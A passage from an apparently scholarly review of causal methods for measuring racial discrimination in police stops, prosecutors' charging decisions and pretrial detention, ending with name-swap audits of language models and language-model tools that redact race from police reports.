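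Knox and colleagues then reanalyzed about 5 million New York pedestrian stops from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had used in a well-known study of police use of force. After adjusting for recorded factors, they estimated with the ordinary method that being Black led to 3.9 extra handcuffings per 1,000 encounters and being Hispanic led to 0.4. The corrected estimates were at least 15.5 and 13.0. Under the ordinary method, about 10 percent of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have happened had they been white, compared with 39 percent under the corrected method.

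Two published corrections changed some numbers but not the conclusions. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's *Erratum* (2020) lowered the text's figure for Hispanic civilians whom officers pushed against a wall from at least 26 per 1,000 to at least 22. Their *Corrigendum* (2026) disclosed that, because of a coding error, the table of results by type of force had used a ρ of 0.35 for Black civilians instead of the intended 0.32. The 15.5 handcuffings quoted in the text match the intended ρ, but the faulty table gave a lower bound of 16.6.

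The correction that raises the figure from 10 to 39 percent adds ρ times the white force rate, and would do so even if officers treated everyone identically after a stop. It counts force that followed from discriminatory stops, which matters a great deal to the people stopped but is outside the second-stage effect. The jump therefore does not mean that the ordinary method badly mismeasured what officers do after a stop.

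Better data could replace the borrowed value of ρ. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record a sample of all passing drivers and linking their license plates to police records, which would show which drivers officers saw but did not stop. Researchers could then estimate the total effect, but they would still need to measure things like an officer's temper to isolate the part that arose after the stop.

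### The direction of the bias

Under the critics' assumptions, records of stops always understate discrimination. That result depends heavily on the assumption that encounters in which police would stop only a minority civilian are no more likely to lead to force than encounters in which they would stop anyone. Knox and colleagues cite Macartan Humphreys's work on what happens when their assumptions change, and Humphreys gives a counterexample in which the records overstate discrimination.

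Humphreys imagines two types of officer, one diligent and the other lazy but violent. Each type encounters equal numbers of minority and white civilians. For every 1,000 encounters with each group, their stops would be as follows.

| Officers and civilians | Stops | Stops with force |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent officers, white civilians | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| Diligent officers, minority civilians | 600 | 120 (20%) |
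| Violent officers, white civilians | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Violent officers, minority civilians | 200 | 180 (90%) |

If the records do not identify the type of officer, a researcher sees force in 300 of 800 minority stops and 60 of 600 white stops, a gap of 0.28. The second-stage effect is 0.25, averaged over all 1,400 stops. Race raises the chance of force by 0.1 in the 1,100 stops made by diligent officers and by 0.8 in the 300 made by violent officers. The simple comparison is too high because violent officers made a quarter of the minority stops but only about a fifth of all stops. The 0.28 gap also exceeds the total effect among people stopped, which is 0.26.

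Small changes to these numbers would still produce an overestimate, so the result is no more a coincidence than the underestimate in the jaywalking example. The direction of the error depends on which officers discriminate most in their stops. If the most violent officers do, minority-only encounters can be more dangerous than always-stop encounters, and the records may overstate discrimination after the stop. Subset ignorability lies on the boundary between overestimation and underestimation.

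### Estimates from outside data

In *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, Zhao, Keele and two other statisticians (2022) tried to estimate the total effect with fewer assumptions. They first showed that the effect among stopped people can be misleading and can be negative even when officers discriminate against minorities in both stops and force. This can happen when there are some white-only encounters and white civilians greatly outnumber minorities, because white-only stops then make up much of the records. Assuming there are no white-only encounters removes the paradox, but Zhao calls that assumption "ironic" in a blog post, since it guarantees in advance that any discrimination in stops is against minorities.

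Zhao and colleagues instead divide the risk of force for a minority civilian by the risk for a white civilian, across all encounters. This risk ratio equals

(minority force rate ÷ white force rate) × (odds that a stop involves a minority civilian ÷ odds that an encounter does)

Police records supply every quantity in the formula except the odds that an encounter involves a minority civilian. In the paper's illustration, minority civilians are involved in 80 percent of stops but only 25 percent of encounters. The odds are 4 for stops and 1/3 for encounters, so the second factor, which is their ratio, is 12. The formula assumes that all uses of force are reported and that race is as good as random among encounters with the same recorded factors. It requires no assumptions about white-only encounters or about which stops are more severe.

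In the New York data, the ordinary ratio was 1.29, so stopped Black civilians faced a 29 percent higher risk of force than stopped white civilians. With the adjustment, the ratio rose to between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which survey served as a proxy for encounters. The lowest figure came from a population survey of the New York metropolitan area and the highest from a national survey about contact with the police.

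These ratios suggest that discrimination in stops may account for much more of the danger than anything visible in the stop records, but the size of the ratios is very uncertain. Neither survey counts the people whom officers see. Zhao and colleagues call the surveys crude approximations and acknowledge that leaving out civilians' visible behavior may have inflated the results. Knox and colleagues had already questioned this use of population figures because police often stop people who live elsewhere. Central Park, for example, has its own precinct with 25 recorded residents, so data on those residents are almost useless for estimating whom officers meet there.

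The bounds and the risk ratio both assume that, given the recorded factors, officers are equally likely to encounter minority civilians. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) tested how much the results depend on this assumption in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*. An officer who readily uses force might also prefer to patrol blocks with more minority residents. Minority civilians would then experience more force even if that officer treated everyone on those blocks alike.

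In their analysis, the researcher chooses a level of discrimination in stops, then adds the missing white civilians to the data and records no force for each. Suppose the records contain one minority stop and one white stop, both with force, so the gap is zero. If at least half of the encounters that could have led to a stop were ones in which officers would stop a minority civilian but not a white one, the researcher adds two white civilians whom officers let pass. The white force rate falls to one third, and the gap rises to two thirds.

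The second step allows the chance of encountering a minority civilian to vary within the same patrol setting. A number called Γ (gamma) caps how much the odds can differ between two encounters. When Γ is 1, the odds are equal. When it is 1.5, one encounter could have a 50 percent chance of involving a minority civilian and another a 60 percent chance. For each value of Γ, the researcher checks whether the evidence of discrimination would hold under the least favorable pattern that value permits. The method still assumes that force never occurs without a stop and that there are no white-only encounters.

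The first step, applied to the New York stops, produced a substantial racial disparity in force at plausible levels of discrimination in stops, as Knox and colleagues had found. But modest departures from equal encounter odds were enough to overturn the conclusion that officers' discrimination caused the disparity. Officers can choose which streets to patrol but not who lives there, so Leavitt and colleagues used census data to check whether departures that large were possible, and found that most patrol areas were mixed enough to allow them. One cannot tell from the stop records whether officers' patrols actually varied in this way.

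## What an effect of perceived race shows in law, institutions and algorithms

Hidden differences between people can bias any comparison of them. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying settings in which perceived race itself varies, either because the researchers hid a suspect's race from the prosecutor or because officers recorded the same driver's race differently on different occasions.

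### Hiding race from prosecutors

In *Blind Justice* (2021), Chohlas-Wood, Nudell, Nyarko, Goel and two colleagues describe software that removes racial cues from police reports. They tried it out in the district attorney's office of a large American county. The software replaces stated race, names, hair and eye color, and locations with neutral labels, so a named victim becomes "Victim 1" throughout. It also hides officers' names, since prosecutors may remember where an officer is stationed, but it leaves phrases like "black jacket" unchanged.

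Prosecutors reviewed each selected case twice. On the first working morning after a suspect arrived in jail, they read the masked report and recorded whether they expected to press charges. A day or two later they saw everything, including the original report and any photos or video, and made the final decision. If they changed their minds, they had to explain why in writing.

To check the masking, a member of the research team read pairs of masked reports, only one of which involved a Black suspect, and correctly identified that report 70 percent of the time. A computer model using only the alleged offenses would have been right 63 percent of the time, and one using the full unmasked file 92 percent of the time.

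The software selected up to 20 felony cases a day at random, but a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the masked review, so the trial was not fully randomized. Prosecutors completed just over 400 masked reviews. The final charging rates were as follows.

| Suspects | With masked review | Without masked review |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 68% | 51% |
| White | 55% | 49% |
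| All, including other groups | 57% | 52% |

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of masking after adjusting for the suspect's history, the alleged crime and the individual prosecutor. They took this as further evidence that race has little influence on charging in that county, where they had also found no significant racial gap in six years of earlier records.

The trial was too small to add much to that evidence. Prosecutors charged Black suspects 7 percentage points more often than white suspects without masking, and 3 points less often with it. The margin of error on this 10-point change is roughly 13 points either way, so it is only weak evidence that masking removed a bias against Black suspects. The gap between Hispanic and white suspects also moved in the opposite direction.

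The trial also did not measure the effect defined in the framework. Gaebler and colleagues point out that it masked the suspect's race but did not switch it. This introduced a third condition, in which the prosecutor doesn't know the suspect's race, and that condition lasted only until the second review. Prosecutors leaned toward charging in 68 percent of cases after reading the masked report but charged in only 57 percent in the end. They reversed themselves in about a third of cases, and the new evidence they saw could explain this as easily as learning the suspect's race could.

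Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) later registered a randomized trial, also titled *Blind Justice*, to test whether masking reduces bias or has unintended effects, such as changing charging rates for everyone. Arnold Ventures, which funds the trial, lists prosecutors' offices in Missouri, Washington and California as sites on its *Blind Justice RCT* page. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, September 2026) described the trial as recently concluded but gave no results.

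### The same driver, recorded differently

Police officers sometimes disagree about a driver's race. Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, used such disagreements to compare drivers with themselves. They linked state patrol stops in Arizona, Colorado and Texas by driver and found 54,170 people whom officers had recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. These drivers accounted for 157,755 stops. The model was

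y_it = α_i + βX_it + δr_it + ε_it

Here y_it is 1 if officers searched driver i at stop t, and r_it is 1 if the officer recorded the driver as Hispanic and 0 if white. X_it contains details such as time and place, and ε_it is random variation. Each driver has a separate baseline, α_i, so anything about the driver that stays the same from stop to stop cancels out. The quantity of interest, δ, is the change in the chance of a search when an officer perceives the same driver as Hispanic rather than white.

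The estimate was 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.5. That is small in absolute terms but about a quarter of the average search rate of 1.7 percent. The estimate changed little when Gera and Pierson adjusted for the time and place of the stop and the individual officer. They also found a gap of the same size in arrests.

Only factors that vary between stops of the same driver and affect both the search and the officer's impression of race can bias this comparison, far fewer than in ordinary benchmark analysis. For example, the search might have come first and influenced the race the officer recorded. Gera and Pierson think this is less likely because people judge race very quickly, and argue that it would also be troubling. Officers might also misrecord race deliberately. Journalists reported in 2015 that Texas police were recording Hispanic drivers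 as white, so the study used Texas data only from 2016.

Gera and Pierson do not cite the framework, although they thank Gaebler and Goel for help with the data. Like SATE_M, their estimate concerns what happens after a stop. It applies only to drivers whose race officers disagree about, and may not hold for drivers whom every officer would record as Hispanic.

### What an official perceives

Clothing is a difficult case for this test. An officer might record a driver as Hispanic partly because of his work clothes and old truck, and search him partly for the same reason. Researchers could disagree about whether the clothes are a hidden factor that biases the estimate or part of what the officer perceived as race.

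Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that this problem affects the whole approach, using Gaebler and colleagues' charging study as their main example. On what they call a thin view, perceiving race means perceiving traits such as skin color or ancestry, and everything else is a separate factor. They defend a thicker view, drawn from critical race theory and social psychology, on which perceiving someone's race also brings to mind beliefs about how people of that race live and how others treat them. Those beliefs shape how the observer understands everything else. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black.

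Suppose a prosecutor reads two files that both list no prior arrests. If the prosecutor believes that police arrest Black people more readily, a clean record will seem more surprising for the Black suspect than for the white one, and the prosecutor will infer something different from each file. If both suspects were also arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the white suspect will seem out of place and the Black suspect will not. On this view, matching two people on one characteristic makes them differ on another.

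Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also reject the distinction between prosecutors' own discrimination and the accumulated effects of earlier discrimination, because the earlier discrimination helped create the associations that prosecutors have when they read a file. They demand that researchers state which differences they think an official may fairly act on, not that researchers stop testing for discrimination. If prosecutors charge white suspects more often than Black suspects with the same number of prior arrests, the charging rates cannot show whether this is bias against white people or a fair allowance for heavier policing of Black people.

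This objection leaves the measurement largely intact. SATE_M compares decisions on one written file under two stated races, so the effect already includes any influence of race on how prosecutors interpret a criminal record. The formula that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose instead also compares two files that match on paper. But they are right that calling the effect discrimination, or calling its absence fairness, assumes that people with matching files deserve the same decision. That assumption is reasonable for prosecutors, whose job is to judge the case in front of them, but it is a moral and legal one that data cannot confirm.

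### Keeping race as a cause

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept the thick view for the sake of argument and try to show that race can still be a cause. A causal model needs variables that can be changed separately, but if names like Jamal are part of what being Black means in American society, nobody can change race while holding fixed everything that makes it up. Mossé and colleagues think that replacing race with perceived race, as Greiner and Rubin proposed, leads to the same problem, because perceptions of race are tied to perceptions of names and schools.

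Their solution is to treat race as a coarser description of a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and social position. A bird trained to peck at red objects will peck at both crimson and scarlet ones. Red and crimson are not competing causes of the pecking, because red is a coarser description of the same color. An experimenter who changes Greg to Jamal on a résumé changes one of the details that make up race, and can test an effect of race this way.

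The comparison with color works best if every way of changing race has about the same effect. Changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, on a résumé may affect callbacks differently from changing Greg to Jamal. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that when the effects differ, researchers must decide how to combine them, and that this decision depends partly on what the researchers think discrimination is. Mossé and colleagues still hold that race can cause worse treatment, but they agree with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that choosing the comparison requires a moral judgment.

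In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) treats that choice as one of several well-defined effects. Leavitt cites Gaebler and colleagues and uses prosecutors' charging decisions as the running example. An all-else-equal effect compares Black and white suspects whose files are otherwise identical. A within-race effect lets other features differ as they typically do between the groups, so it might compare a Black suspect arrested in Brownsville with a white suspect arrested on Manhattan's wealthy Upper East Side. Mixed effects hold some features fixed and let others vary.

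A hypothetical example shows how much these two effects can differ. Suppose prosecutors charge 60 percent of people arrested in Brownsville and 40 percent of people arrested on the Upper East Side, whatever their race. Suppose also that 80 percent of Black suspects and 20 percent of white suspects were arrested in Brownsville, and the rest on the Upper East Side. The all-else-equal effect is zero. The within-race effect is (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) − (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40), or 12 percentage points.

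The choice also mattered in real data when Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on how Hispanic voters evaluate candidates. The all-else-equal effect of a candidate being Hispanic was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive.

Researchers have less control when they change only a cue. If a file identifies a suspect only as DeShawn or Connor, the name may change what the prosecutor assumes about his neighborhood and criminal record as well as his race. Leavitt argues that the result is still an effect of perceived race, but only for readers whose perception of race the name changes. In his view, that effect also comes with whatever else the name leads them to assume. The calculation also assumes that the name affects the decision only through such perceptions, and not, for instance, because the prosecutor dislikes its sound.

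SATE_M is an all-else-equal effect, so in the Brownsville example it would be zero, even though Black suspects would face charges more often. Whether zero is the right answer depends on the researcher's legal question.

### Causation, intent and disparate treatment

Gaebler and colleagues say that SATE_M "closely maps to the legal notion of disparate treatment", which by their definition involves intent. But SATE_M measures the effect of perceived race, not the motive behind it. It would be positive whether prosecutors were hostile to Black suspects, had an unconscious bias, or believed that juries convict Black defendants more readily.

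An effect of perceived race fits the law most closely where the legal test is causal. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about an employer who fired a gay man, the Supreme Court described the test under Title VII as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. But Mossé and colleagues point out that the justices disagreed about what to hold fixed. The majority compared the man with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

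The Constitution is the main legal limit on discrimination by prosecutors, and it requires a defendant to show intent. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, the Supreme Court has only once, in 1886, found that officials enforced a criminal law in violation of the Equal Protection Clause. Its 1996 decision in *Armstrong* made it nearly impossible for defendants to obtain evidence of selective prosecution from the government unless they can already show that prosecutors spared similarly situated people. Benchmark analysis could help show this, but it requires records that defendants lack. An average over thousands of files would also be better evidence about an office than about why one prosecutor charged one person. A positive SATE_M is therefore good evidence that race affected decisions but weaker evidence of intent.

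An estimate near zero leaves out a different kind of harm. In the 1,637 drug-possession cases in the charging data, prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at nearly equal rates, yet 464 of the 748 people they charged, or 62 percent, were Black. That share therefore mostly reflects whom the police arrested.

A policy of charging drug possession whenever the evidence is good enough could fall mainly on Black residents even if every prosecutor ignored race. Whether that burden is justified is a question of disparate impact, and estimating SATE_M does not help answer it.

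### Discrimination across several officials

A related limitation arises when several officials make decisions in sequence, as in pretrial detention, the jailing of defendants before trial. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel write in their 2023 article on detention that studies of race's effect on a decision usually adopt "a narrow definition of discrimination as disparate treatment" (quoted in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann).

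A hypothetical example shows what that definition can miss. In it, 100 Black and 100 white defendants pose the same risk. Prosecutors ask the court to detain 60 of the Black defendants and 50 of the white ones. Judges grant 80 percent of the requests regardless of race, so they detain 48 Black and 40 white defendants. A study of how judges rule on these requests would correctly find no discrimination by the judges, although 8 more Black defendants are in jail. If judges granted only 76 percent of the requests for white defendants, the gap would grow to 10.

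Studying each decision separately shows who could fix the problem. Retraining the judges, for example, would not affect the first 8 detentions. But a researcher who has studied only the judges cannot conclude that the court system treats defendants equally, because that depends on the total effect.

### Names in prompts and race-blind software

Researchers can test a language model much as they test an employer, by changing a name. Nyarko has co-written an audit of this kind. Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend whether to approve loans. The researcher submits otherwise identical applications under the names Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. Because the output can vary by chance, the researcher submits each version many times and compares the average recommendations.

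A researcher can run a model on two versions of an application that differ only in the name, and so observe both potential outcomes. The main obstacle in studies of human decisions is that one of these outcomes is missing. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, the researcher needs no assumption about hidden differences between applicants.

As with résumés, the name may suggest income, age or neighborhood as well as race. A researcher can investigate this by supplying the missing information. Leavitt describes an experiment by Butler and Broockman, who wrote to state legislators under racially distinctive names and stated the writer's political party in some letters, so that legislators would not have to guess it from race. A prompt to a loan model could likewise state the applicant's income. If the gap in recommendations then shrank, assumptions about income probably explained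 part of it. Even if changing the name had no effect, the model could still give worse recommendations to people from largely Black neighborhoods.

Language models now also help hide race from human decision-makers. A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report that omits stated race, names and skin color. Walia and colleagues built bc2, a tool that uses a language model to remove this information, along with locations, hairstyles and eye color. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on 1,067 police reports from around the country, 3.3 percent of the redacted reports still contained information the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove.

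Even perfect compliance with the law would leave many clues to race. Walia and colleagues used a language model to rate how strongly details in 1,445 reports suggested that the arrested person was not white, then tested how well those ratings predicted the recorded race. With all the details included, the predictions correctly picked out the non-white person from a pair of arrestees in the same county, one white and one not, 82 percent of the time. Leaving out what the law covers reduced this to 70 percent, and leaving out everything bc2 targets reduced it to 63 percent. Basic facts alone, such as the alleged offense, gave 53 percent, barely better than guessing.

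These figures support the view that readers infer race from many cues at once, and they show why nobody can remove every cue. A victim's quoted words may reveal a dialect, for example, but the prosecutor needs to know what the victim said. Even when race is hidden, prosecutors may still imagine it. Walia and colleagues warn that where most suspects come from one disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume every masked suspect belongs to it and treat them all more harshly.
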